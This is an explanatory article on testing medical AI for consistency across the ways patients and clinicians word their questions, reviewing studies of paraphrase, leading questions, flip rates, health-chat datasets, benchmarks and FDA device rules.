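# Testing medical AI on the ways patients and clinicians word their questions

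## What does it mean to test a medical AI on wording?

Medical AI includes software that reads a written description of a health problem and returns a diagnosis, a recommendation or advice. Much of this software now runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Testing the software on wording means submitting the same clinical problem in several phrasings and checking whether the answer stays the same when it should. Test cases are usually written like medical textbooks and exams, whereas doctors type abbreviations and patients write more or less as they speak.

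Take a man of 58 who feels pressure in his chest when he climbs stairs. His case could reach the software in any of these forms:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Exam vignette | A 58-year-old man reports three months of retrosternal pressure on climbing stairs that resolves within five minutes of rest. He has hypertension and smokes one pack of cigarettes a day. What is the most likely diagnosis? |
| Clinician's shorthand | 58M, HTN, smoker 1 ppd. 3 mo retrosternal pressure on stairs, resolves <5 min w/ rest. Dx? |
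| Worried patient | I'm a man of 58 and for three months now I've been getting this heavy pressure in the middle of my chest every time I take the stairs. It goes if I sit down, five minutes at most. I have high blood pressure and I smoke a pack a day and I'm scared. What's wrong with me? |
| Leading question | I'm 58, male, high blood pressure, pack a day. For three months I've had a heavy pressure behind my breastbone when I climb stairs, and it goes within five minutes if I rest. That's just heartburn, right? |

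A competent clinician would conclude from all four wordings that the man probably has angina, the discomfort that comes on when the heart muscle gets too little blood, and that someone should examine his heart soon. Two wordings are clinically equivalent if a competent clinician would infer the same facts and the same urgency from both.

The first row is a vignette, a short written patient case that serves as a test item. The second and third rows restate it in other registers, the varieties of language people use in different situations. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) takes the term "register" from sociolinguistics and applies it to the way patients describe their illness. Register depends on the situation as much as on the person, since a doctor who types "58M, HTN" into a chart will write full sentences in a letter to a colleague.

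A paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep the clinical content the same, though the writer can drop or add a fact without noticing. Paraphrased prompts can convey the same message without sharing a single word, as an example in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) shows.

The last row adds framing, which is wording that suggests an answer. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) pairs questions that differ in framing, such as whether a treatment is safe for a condition and whether it is dangerous for it. The same clinical trials are relevant to both questions, so the conclusion about the treatment should not depend on which one the patient asks.

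Real messages mix these features. The worried patient's message above changes register and also expresses fear, and the leading question is both slanted and in everyday speech. An experimenter who wants to know which feature changed an answer has to vary them separately, which is hard to do.

### From text to answer

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, give the example of "Unreal!", which may become "Un", "real" and "!". The model then uses the whole sequence of tokens to compute the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

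"Retrosternal pressure" and "heavy pressure in the middle of my chest" are different sequences of tokens, so a model's computation starts from different numbers. A model trained on a lot of text learns to treat many such sequences alike, and a good one will usually reach the same diagnosis from both phrases. But no step in the computation checks whether two inputs mean the same thing or makes the answers match when they do.

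Words also bring associations that the speaker did not intend. Singh and colleagues describe a patient with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that affects behaviour and language. In the clinical version of the case, the patient has "no hallucinations". In a retelling that draws on family and tradition, the patient reports not seeing "phantoms or spirits that are not there". Both statements deny hallucinations. With the clinical version, 8 of 11 models chose the correct answer, Pick's disease, but with the retelling, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations. The models probably gave more weight to the mention of spirits than to the "not" in front of it. These were openly available models of 3 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026. The case shows how wording can mislead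 a model, but not how often this happens in better ones.

### How testers score medical AI

The standard way to test a medical AI is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure. The best-known medical example, MedQA, uses multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. A model's accuracy is the share of questions for which its choice matches the answer key. Models are easy to compare because they all answer the same questions. McKinney and colleagues report that specialists increasingly regard such tests as insufficient evidence that a model is ready for the clinic, because they measure recall of facts more than usefulness in practice.

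*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes two other ways to grade answers, using either a panel of clinicians or a second AI model as the judge. Both can handle free text, which an answer key cannot. Newer benchmarks are also broader, and one of them, MedHELM, covers 121 clinical tasks. But neither these grading methods nor broader coverage by itself adds a second wording of the same case.

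*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a correct final answer to one version of a question does not show whether the model's explanation would hold up under a clinically equivalent rephrasing. Singh and colleagues state that benchmarks that present each case only once cannot detect the failure their study found. Garcia and colleagues warn that once a benchmark is public, its questions may enter the training data of later models and inflate their scores. Such a model may answer a case more accurately in the benchmark's wording than in any other, and a test that uses only that wording cannot show this.

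### Accuracy gap, flip rate and run-to-run variation

Suppose a tester writes ten cases in two clinically equivalent wordings, A and B, and submits wording A a second time as a check.

| Case | Wording A | Wording A again | Wording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right | right |
| 7 | right | right | wrong |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | right |

The accuracy gap is the difference in the share of correct answers between two wordings of the same cases. Here the model gets eight out of ten right with both wording A and wording B, so the gap is zero. The flip rate is the share of paraphrase pairs on which the answer changes, and here it is four in ten. Two losses and two gains cancel in the average, but the patients in cases 7 and 8 still lose the right diagnosis if they use wording B.

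Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found much the same pattern in 13 language models. Rewording typically changed overall accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, yet for some models and question sets as many as 23% of the questions changed between right and wrong. The questions were factual and mathematical, not clinical cases, and the models were either fairly small or from the GPT-4.1 generation or earlier, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current medical systems. In any system, though, a small accuracy gap can occur alongside a high flip rate.

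The answer in case 8 also changed when the tester submitted exactly the same text again. Because of this run-to-run variation, the flip in case 8 is poor evidence about wording. Some of the variation arises because the software usually picks each token partly by chance. Testers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but even the lowest setting does not always remove the variation. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, submitted 400 real hospital cases at temperature zero, three times in each version. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in 95.1% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 93.4%. For MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, the figure was 17.8%.

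When a model is that unsteady, a change in its answer after a change in wording means almost nothing, which is why Xia left the small models out of the main analysis. Even with the best models, a flip rate of 5% could just be the variation that appears when the same question is repeated. To account for this, Yun and colleagues put the same question to a model twice and compare the two answers, which gives them a baseline for judging pairs of oppositely framed questions. Without such a baseline, a flip rate is hard to interpret, whatever statistical test accompanies it.

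### Who is writing, and how many times

A clinician-facing system takes its input from professionals, or from records they wrote, and returns its output to a professional. A patient-facing system deals directly with the patient or a relative. The two will receive input in different registers. Patients are also less able to recognise a wrong answer because they have less medical knowledge, a concern that Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports from an FDA discussion paper.

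A medical AI can also receive a case either in a single submission or through conversation. In single submission, the system gets the whole case at once and answers without asking questions. Xia's examples are decision support inside an electronic health record, triage advice in an emergency department, and the coding of records. In conversational use, the facts emerge as the system and the person exchange several messages. The man with chest pressure might open with "my chest feels tight sometimes", and whether he ever mentions the stairs depends on what the system asks next.

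Wording can therefore affect more in a conversation. In a single submission, the model already has all the facts, so wording can affect only how it reads them. In a conversation, wording can also affect which facts the model gets, because the patient's way of talking shapes the follow-up questions. For this reason, Xia argues that evidence from one mode should not stand in for evidence from the other. That seems right. A chatbot may handle wording badly even if a tool that reads complete records handles it well, so a good result for the tool or a bad result for the chatbot doesn't settle how the other would do.

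Clinicians and patients may each use either single submission or conversation. A doctor may discuss a case with an assistant over a dozen messages, and a patient may paste an entire history into one. The experiment by Singh and colleagues tests patients' language in single submissions.

### Medical devices and intended use

Regulators get involved when the software is a medical device, which in United States law depends on its purpose. FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* quotes the statute, which defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or meant to prevent, treat, ease or cure disease. Software that serves a medical purpose on its own, without hardware, is called software as a medical device. The same language model can therefore power a product that is not a device, such as a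 tool for drafting business letters, and one that probably is, such as an app that tells people what their chest pain means.

The intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for, who uses it and on whom. "Helps emergency physicians assess adults with chest pain" and "advises adults at home whether to seek care for chest pain" are two intended uses, even if the same model does both.

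Whether the software counts as a device can depend on the user named in that statement. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The law excludes some software for clinicians if it meets several conditions. One is that the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. Software for urgent decisions still counts as a device because there is no time for such a review. FDA gives an example close to the case of the man on the stairs. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against a function that uses blood pressure, smoking and similar data to estimate a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events for a clinician to consider, but it still oversees a function that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours.

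There is little precedent for judging devices that take free text as input. FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, where the input is largely images and signals. None of the devices appeared to use generative AI, which composes its own text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

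Regulators approve a device on evidence that it works in its intended use, and the people named in that intended use word their questions in their own ways. Suppose a manufacturer tests an advice app on 1,000 vignettes, each in one wording, and the app gets 95% right. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 percentage points either side of that score. This range reflects chance variation in which cases were included, so another 1,000 vignettes of the same kind would probably have given a similar score. But the score might have been different if the same 1,000 patients had written in their own words, and the interval doesn't include that variation because the test used only one wording per case. Adding more vignettes with one wording each would narrow the interval without measuring the effect of wording.

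How much this matters depends on the intended use. A device that receives only fixed fields from a structured record will receive few wordings, and a test with one wording per case may come close to covering them. An app that patients type into will receive thousands, and hardly any of its users write the way the vignettes are written. The manufacturer may make a robustness claim, which is a claim that performance holds across a named range of inputs, and say that a model this capable will handle all of these wordings. That may well be true of the strongest models, at least when they receive the complete case at once. Supporting the claim requires testing the same cases in more than one wording, and submitting each wording repeatedly to measure how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

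## How do patients and clinicians word their questions, and do test sets reflect it?

Patients who write to a chatbot mostly send short messages and leave out facts that a doctor would want. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations for people seeking health information. The resulting set, HealthChat-11K, has about 11,000 conversations with 25,000 user messages. The average message is 24 tokens long, or roughly 18 English words, and 55% of the conversations consist of one message and one reply. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analyses 1,192 messages from patients who had access to a chatbot in connection with a medical visit, and 81.5% of those conversations had only one patient message.

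The worried message quoted earlier, from the man with chest pressure, is 57 words long, about three times the average in HealthChat-11K. Closer to that average, he might write these 18 words: "I get a heavy pressure in my chest when I climb stairs, is that from smoking or what?" This version leaves out his age, his blood pressure, the three months and the relief at rest. A clinician would still think of angina, but would have to ask whether the pressure goes away with rest and whether it is getting worse before judging how urgent the case is.

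Patients often don't know which facts matter. Paruchuri and colleagues describe a user who asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called the cause genetic. Other users asked for recommendations and then explained that their clinician had already ruled them out.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) gives some idea of how often users leave out an important fact. The researchers paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, which contained 15,555 health conversations. For 5,657 of these, the user had revealed something lasting about their health or circumstances in an earlier conversation. An AI judge scored the safety of ChatGPT's replies twice, first without those earlier facts and then with them. About a quarter of the conversations that looked low-risk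 the first time looked high-risk the second time. For example, a user might ask for a fitness plan without repeating that they had an ulcer or an operation. The exact share is uncertain because the scores come from a model, not doctors, and these conversations were riskier than average to begin with.

Some users try to give all the relevant details. In a small study, *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), participants recalled what clinicians usually ask, such as when a symptom began and how severe it was, and used these questions as a checklist. Several participants had graduate degrees, so the habit may be less common among patients in general.

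Readers also can't always tell from a question whether there is a patient at all. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. They classed over 40% as general information, but point out that someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be taking it or may just be curious. One in seven conversations about symptoms or existing conditions concerned somebody else, such as a child or a parent, whose symptoms the user then has to describe second-hand.

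### Leading questions, emotion and spelling

Leading questions are common when people ask about treatment. Paruchuri and colleagues counted a question as leading if the person named a treatment and sought confirmation, for instance by asking whether a certain drug would work for a certain condition. About 23% of the messages seeking a treatment recommendation contained a leading question. A language model labelled the messages, and human labels matched the model's in 88% of the 100 messages checked.

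A leading question does no harm if the treatment it suggests is appropriate, so two clinicians checked the suggested treatments in 75 of these questions. One judged the treatment inappropriate in 26 cases and the other in 28. Both judged it inappropriate in 18 cases (24%), and they disagreed about another 18. So perhaps a quarter of leading questions suggest a clearly unsuitable treatment. In one case, a parent wanted to perform a medical procedure on a child at home. The chatbot warned that only professionals should do it, but then gave instructions.

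Emotion is harder to count. In HealthChat-11K, 1.99% of conversations contain a negative interaction, which includes disagreeing with the chatbot, and 1.23% contain a positive one. These figures may be low partly because people hold back when they know their messages will enter a public collection. Posts on medical forums can be much more emotional. *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations* (Rahman and Lybarger, 2025) quotes a 364-word post about a mother who lost her foot in a car accident two decades earlier and had it reattached. "Her mental health is so bad because she is living in constant pain", her child writes, and compares her life to torture. The medical question comes at the end and reads, in full, "Where do we go from here?"

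How often people ask about emotional health also varies by time of day and country. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that these questions increase in the evening and at night. Among the donated ChatGPT conversations, emotional wellbeing accounted for 17.2% of health conversations in Brazil but 1.8% in Nigeria. A test set drawn from one country could therefore contain far too many or far too few questions about emotional health to represent another.

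These studies can't show how often patients misspell words, write in dialect or mix languages, because their methods removed or obscured much of this. Paruchuri and colleagues kept only English conversations and let their filtering model treat largely unintelligible ones as out of scope. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted conversations by topic before looking for health questions, and their search skipped the 5% to 9% of each country's conversations that fitted no topic. These were typically very short, off-topic, or a mixture of languages or computer code. Only about 45% of the Copilot conversations were in English, but the analysis used English summaries of all of them. *Directional AI Advice* prints its example messages in translation.

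So the rates of these features are unknown, and they may well be high. HealthChat-11K would probably have left out a patient's message that used "sugar" for diabetes in a sentence half in Hindi and half in English, and a summary of the message would have been in standard English.

### Everyday words and medical words

Researchers studied the difference between patients' and professionals' vocabulary long before chatbots. In *Exploring and Developing Consumer Health Vocabularies* (2006), Zeng and Tse distinguish lexical, semantic and explanatory mismatches.

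In a lexical mismatch, patients and clinicians use different words for the same thing, such as "nosebleed" and "epistaxis". In a semantic mismatch, they use the same word with different meanings. A patient may say "chronic pain" and mean severe pain, while a doctor takes it to mean pain that has lasted for months. In an explanatory mismatch, they have different ideas of how the illness works. A patient who thinks hypertension means being too tense may report having it "only at work" and take the tablets only on stressful days.

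Zeng and Tse wanted to build a vocabulary that links laypeople's expressions to professional concepts. Such a vocabulary deals well with lexical mismatches. It helps less with the other two kinds, because a reader can't tell from the phrase "chronic pain" that the patient means something unusual by it. A clinician would find out by asking how long the pain has lasted. Test questions made by replacing medical terms with everyday synonyms therefore imitate only part of the way patients speak.

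Patients also use medical language, often by copying it. *7 ways to handle the patient who brought AI to the visit* (Physicians Practice, 2026) reports a poll by the health research organisation KFF, in which a third of US adults said they had asked a chatbot about health in the past year. Of these, 41% had uploaded test results or clinical notes. A patient's message may therefore be one anxious sentence followed by a page of a radiologist's report. Paruchuri and colleagues note that users also sometimes pretend to be clinicians so that the chatbot will answer more freely. A system that relies on vocabulary alone to tell patients from clinicians will sometimes be wrong.

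### How clinicians ask

The first research on clinicians' questions looked at what doctors asked colleagues or looked up in books. Ely and colleagues (2000), in *A Taxonomy of Generic Clinical Questions*, sorted 1,396 questions from primary care doctors in Iowa and Oregon into 64 generic types. The most common type, "What is the drug of choice for condition x?", made up 11% of the questions. Questions about the cause of a symptom and questions about which test to choose came next, at 8% each. In these generic forms, the questions are short and leave a lot unstated. A doctor who asks for the drug of choice has usually settled on a diagnosis and has a particular patient in mind, but the question may not mention that patient's age or kidney function.

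Clinicians seem to use AI tools in a similar way. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* describes a clinician who types a brief history into a chatbot to check that a management plan is sound. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically formed their own view first, then asked a language model to confirm or challenge it. They also asked for diagnoses they had not thought of. Clinicians may word these two requests differently. "What else could this be?" is open, while "Does this fit angina?" contains the doctor's hypothesis, which makes it a leading question much like the patient's "That's just heartburn, right?"

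Clinicians write in the style of medical notes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) describes this style as telegraphic, with sentence fragments and many abbreviations. Abbreviations save time but can be ambiguous. "CP" can stand for chest pain or cerebral palsy, and "MS" for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. Colleagues on the same ward know which one the writer means, but a model has only the surrounding text, and a ten-word query may contain little of it.

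A clinician can also paste in a whole note. The query is then long and contains far more facts than the question needs, some perhaps copied from earlier notes and out of date. It is unclear how often clinicians do this or how long their typical query is. No dataset of clinicians' queries is as detailed as HealthChat-11K. The interviews and descriptions above show what clinicians want from the tools but not the words they type, so any claim that a test set is typical of clinicians' queries rests on weak evidence.

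### Who wrote the words in the test sets

In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected the MedQA questions from professional medical board exams: 12,723 in English and 48,374 in simplified or traditional Chinese. To be fair, an exam question has to include every fact that the answer depends on, in standard terms. MedQA is therefore a good test of medical knowledge, but its wording is a poor sample of how people ask for help.

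MedQA has also become too easy. In 2020, the best method that Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% of the English questions right. By 2025, when OpenAI released its HealthBench benchmark, models were scoring close to 100% on exam sets of this kind, according to Ethan Goh of Stanford, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. OpenAI developed the scenarios with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) describes the users as simulated, and Paruchuri and colleagues also class the conversations as synthetic. Rajkomar and colleagues had a language model tag each conversation, and it attributed 3,692 to patients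 or other laypeople and 1,308 to health professionals.

MedRedQA has the opposite strength, because its questions are in real people's own words, with their digressions and their distress. It contains 51,000 questions that members of the public posted on AskDocs, a Reddit forum, between 2013 and 2022. However, these people were writing to human doctors rather than to an AI. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) notes that all the answers come from verified doctors. Where a post had several answers, the set uses the one with the most votes, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions* (2025).

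The table compares HealthBench and MedRedQA with the real chats in HealthChat-11K. The HealthBench figures cover only its lay part, and the MedRedQA figures cover only the 5,081 lay questions in its test portion.

| Set | Who wrote the user's words | Typical length | Only one user message | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthChat-11K | Chatbot users | 24 tokens (mean) | 55% | All |
| HealthBench | Simulated users | 16 words (median) | 59% | 82% |
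| MedRedQA | Members of the public on a forum | 150 words (median) | 99.8% | All |

HealthBench resembles real chats in length and number of messages, but its wording is simulated. MedRedQA has real wording, but its posts are about eight times as long as the messages people send to a chatbot. Someone posting on a forum has good reason to include everything, because they may get only one reply, possibly a day later, whereas a chatbot user can add details afterwards. Good results on MedRedQA are therefore weak evidence of how well a system handles an 18-word message that lacks half the facts. HealthChat-11K has real, short messages, but it has no doctors' answers to grade against, and some of its conversations were already years old in 2025.

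Both sets also contain few pasted documents. Across the six benchmarks that Rajkomar and colleagues examined, only 0.6% of lay queries included text copied directly from medical records. This figure is a share of queries, so it can't be compared directly with the 41% in the KFF poll, which is the share of people who have ever uploaded something. Even so, few test queries cover this common use.

Newer test sets are more clinically realistic, but most don't add patients' own words. *HealthBench Professional* represents clinicians, with conversations that physicians wrote using ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenAI selected them partly because they were difficult for its current models, so the mix of wordings may not match everyday use. *KlinikeBench* (2026) has 333 tasks, created by clinicians, in which the model must question a virtual patient. Clinicians rated these simulated dialogues higher in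 quality, on average, than reference conversations adapted from real ones. This suggests the simulation is good, but it may also mean that the virtual patients are clearer and more orderly than real ones.

*Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) bases its questions on what people ask Google's Gemini app. The researchers turned common requests into templates, such as whether a certain medication is safe with a certain condition, and had a model fill in the details from a patient's record. They then had the model discard questions that a real user would be unlikely to ask. The resulting questions cover topics from real use but take their wording from the templates, and the final check could remove an odd question that someone did ask.

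Researchers who need several wordings of one case usually have a model rewrite it, but the rewriting may change the facts. Mishra and colleagues used this method on 500 MedQA questions and checked their main result on 84 unedited MedRedQA posts. A small sample of real wording is much better than none, although 84 posts are only enough to detect fairly large differences.

### From test accuracy to accuracy in use

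A system's accuracy in use depends on who its users are. Suppose it answers 95% of questions correctly in clinicians' wording and 85% in patients' wording, and 80% of its users are patients. (The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.) If everyone asks equally often, its accuracy in use is

0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 85% = 19% + 68% = 87%.

A test with only clinicians' wording would show 95% accuracy, or 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, but users get 13, more than twice as many. Out of 10,000 questions, clinicians ask 2,000 and receive 100 wrong answers, while patients ask 8,000 and receive 1,200.

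Adding some patient wording to the test doesn't solve this by itself. A test split evenly between patient and clinician wording would give 90%, which is still too high for this group of users. The tester can either match the mix of wordings to the expected users or report the two accuracies separately. Separate figures are more useful, because a hospital where only clinicians use the system can expect 95%, and the maker of an app for the public can expect 85%. If some users ask far more questions than others, the mix should be based on the number of questions, not the number of people.

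This calculation predicts accuracy in use but doesn't explain the gap. Patients and clinicians also ask about different problems, so a system could do worse with patients because their questions are harder.

### Who is missing from the logs

The people in these collections are not a cross-section of patients. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited through an online platform for paid tasks, and their participants in India and Pakistan were mostly young and male. Only 36 in India and 21 in Pakistan were aged 36 or older. The Copilot study covers one company's consumer product in a single month. The people who posted the questions in MedRedQA were all comfortable enough with written English to describe a medical problem on Reddit.

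Older people are especially scarce in test sets. Rajkomar and colleagues found that only 861 of 18,707 lay queries, or 4.6%, referred to someone over 65. Of these, 659 came from synthetic cases about sleep and fitness data, which leaves 202 in the four other sets. The true number is probably higher because many people don't mention their age, but testers can't use messages that don't state an age to study how older people write.

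People in crisis are also rare. Suicidal thoughts appeared in 73 of the queries, 62 of which were MedRedQA posts. People who can't read or write well, or who have a relative type for them, may not appear at all in their own words.

Privacy makes these gaps hard to fill, because removing names from a message is often not enough to prevent identification. The post about the mother's reattached foot mentions that the family lives in the United Kingdom, and anyone who knows her could probably recognise her from that and the injury. Rewriting the post would protect her better, but it would destroy the wording that a test needs.

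Microsoft's Copilot study covers half a million conversations but contains almost no information about how people phrase things. To protect sensitive data, software first removed names, addresses and similar details, and then a model summarised each conversation in English without the user's original words. No researcher read the conversations.

Researchers can keep more of the original text when users consent to donate their chats. A program on each participant's computer removed personal details before Roy Chowdhury and Garimella received the chats, so they could work with the text. They offer others only the labels for each conversation and the users' age and gender. A manufacturer could likewise test a system on its own users' messages without publishing them, but outsiders would then find it hard to check the test.

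The weighted average also can't show how accurate the system is for the missing groups. Suppose that the 87% above holds for nine-tenths of all questions, and the remaining tenth come from people whose wording no test includes. If the system gets 60% of their questions right, its overall accuracy is 84.3%, less than three percentage points below 87%, even though it gets four in ten of these people's questions wrong.

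## When do two wordings ask the same thing, and when should the answer differ?

Every test of wording depends on a judgement that two wordings ask the same thing and should therefore get the same answer. If that judgement is wrong, the test may count a correct change in the answer as an error.

An answer to a medical question has a clinical conclusion, a level of urgency and a delivery, and each can change separately. For the man with chest pressure on the stairs, the conclusion (probably angina) and the urgency (an examination soon) should stay the same whether he or his doctor types the question, but the delivery should differ. His doctor can work with "probable stable angina" and a list of tests. The man needs an explanation of angina in ordinary words, and he needs to know that he should call an ambulance if the pressure comes on at rest and doesn't go away.

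A test that compares the full text of two answers would count this difference in delivery as inconsistency. Xia limited the problem by asking for the same four items in every answer (leading diagnosis, alternatives, next steps and warning signs) and forbidding comments on how the patient spoke.

### When the words are evidence

A patient might write "I've had a bad headache since this morning" or "I've had the worst headache of my life since this morning". Patients often use the second phrase for the headache of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, according to the review *Subarachnoid hemorrhage*, though it could also just be a more emphatic version of the first. The severity itself does not help with diagnosis, as *Other primary headaches* points out, but it matters whether the pain went from nothing to its maximum within seconds or minutes. The phrase is therefore a reason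 to ask how quickly the headache began. A system that can't ask should at least tell the patient that a sudden onset is an emergency. If this makes its answer to the second wording more urgent than its answer to the first, the difference is warranted.

The absence of a typical phrase is only weak evidence against a serious condition. Sonne, Egholm and colleagues (2021), in *Symptoms presented during emergency telephone calls for patients with spontaneous subarachnoid haemorrhage*, studied recordings of emergency calls in Copenhagen for 224 people with this kind of bleed. Of the 178 who were conscious, 53 (30%) reported no headache during the call, and about half of them had fainted. A test set in which every case of a bleed includes "the worst headache of my life" would therefore be easier than real calls.

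A clinician's term can imply that somebody examined the patient. *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department* describes the Ottawa rule, which doctors use for alert patients with a new, severe headache that peaks within an hour and did not follow an injury. They investigate further if the patient is 40 or older, has neck pain or stiffness, has limited neck flexion, or lost consciousness in front of a witness, or if the headache began during exertion or like a thunderclap. A patient who says "my neck feels stiff" is describing a sensation, whereas "limited neck flexion" means that someone tried to bend the neck and it would not bend fully. Rewording the first as the second therefore adds an examination that the patient did not mention.

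Plain and technical vocabulary should normally lead to the same conclusion with a different explanation. "Nosebleed" and "epistaxis" mean the same thing, but many technical terms have no equally precise everyday equivalent. Yun and colleagues had a model simplify the question of whether "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" works for "uterine carcinosarcoma". The model changed it to whether "treatment after surgery" works for "womb cancer", and the research team, which included a physician and an expert in health communication, kept this version. Uterine carcinosarcoma is rare and aggressive, while most womb cancers are of other types with a better outlook, so the two questions could have different correct answers. The change in meaning mattered less in this experiment because the model also received the summaries of the relevant trials with either question.

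Anxiety is harder to classify. When the man on the stairs adds "and I'm scared", he is reacting to his symptoms, and the medical conclusion should not change, though a good reply would acknowledge the fear. But anxiety can also be a symptom of an overactive thyroid, and a sudden sense of doom can accompany a heart attack or a severe allergic reaction. Removing all emotion from a message before answering it would therefore sometimes remove medically relevant information.

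Researchers who add emotion for a test can also change the facts. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had a model insert words such as "wow" and "really" into patients' messages and treated this as a change of style only. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allowed at most one or two intensifiers per sentence, but they also told the model to "emphasize symptoms slightly", and "really short of breath" is not the same symptom as "short of breath". Physicians' decisions may have shifted with the emphasis. Their decisions on whether to order a test or referral matched the majority view of the original case 92.1% of the time with the original wording and 84.5% with the emphatic wording, although part of this drop may come from a different mix of cases. Hedging raises the same problem, because changing "I blacked out" to "I think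 I maybe blacked out" makes it unclear whether the patient lost consciousness.

The last case is a question that assumes its answer. "That's just heartburn, right?" should get the same conclusion and urgency as a neutral question, and the reply should also correct the assumption. When two questions are framed in opposite ways, the tester has to compare the conclusions rather than the words "yes" and "no", since a safe treatment gets a "yes" to "Is it safe?" and a "no" to "Is it dangerous?".

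Some of the paired templates that Yun and colleagues used are not quite equivalent. The correct answer can be yes both to "Are there scientific studies showing X is good for Y?" and to the same question with "harmful" in place of "good". Another pair begins "My doctor says X will work for Y" or "My doctor says X won't work for Y". A doctor who has examined the patient may know a reason the treatment would fail, so the second version justifies more caution about this patient. But the account of what the trials found, which is what Yun and colleagues compared, should be the same for both versions.

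### The patient who saw no phantoms

The earlier example of the patient with frontotemporal dementia shows how hard it can be to tell whether the answer should change. Singh and colleagues started from a MedQA question about a 53-year-old shopkeeper whose son brings him to a clinic. Over eight months he has become irritable and forgetful, and has struggled with money and with finding words. He is sometimes very rude to customers, and has accused one of using black magic on his shop. He has no hallucinations. The options are Pick's disease (a form of frontotemporal dementia, and the correct answer), Lewy body dementia, Huntington's disease and Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease.

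A model retold the case in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who speaks in terms of family and tradition. Eleven small models then answered each version.

| Voice | How the text denies hallucinations | Pick's | Lewy body | Huntington's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | He "denies" hallucinations | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Financial strain | "I ain't seeing things" | 2 | 8 | 1 |
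| Family and tradition | "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Nothing in these denials justifies changing the answer to Lewy body dementia. The mention of spirits may have contributed to the change, but it can't fully explain it, because the models gave the same answers for the patient under financial strain, who doesn't mention spirits. That patient's version also accidentally ends with the complete original question, in which the denial uses the word "hallucinations".

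The clinical version also changed rudeness to customers to "social disinhibition" and trouble with money to "executive dysfunction". These are textbook terms for signs of frontotemporal dementia, so they supply some of the interpretation that the original left to the reader and may have made the question easier. Both pat ients' versions may have made it harder, because the man describes his own decline with some insight, which people with this disease often lack. In the version about family and tradition, he describes his trouble naming objects by saying that their names "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket".

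A clinician could reasonably draw slightly different facts from the three versions, so they are not strictly clinically equivalent. The models' change of answer still looks like a mistake, since nothing in the patients' versions makes Lewy body dementia the better choice. But the example doesn't show which change of wording caused it. One could test this by changing only the denial in the original question.

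### How researchers make and check equivalent wordings

Language models that rewrite cases don't follow their instructions exactly. The originals averaged 137 words, and Singh and colleagues asked for patients' versions 10 to 25% longer, but got averages of 261 and 301 words. The models also added details, such as a coffee habit for the shopkeeper in one version and fasting and prayer in another. Facts can also become vague. Nearly all the clinical retellings gave the patient's age as a number, but only about half of the patients' versions did. Some of the others spelled the age out in words, and some left the reader to infer it. A doctor using the Ottawa rule might investigate a severe headache in a patient aged 41 but not in one aged 39.

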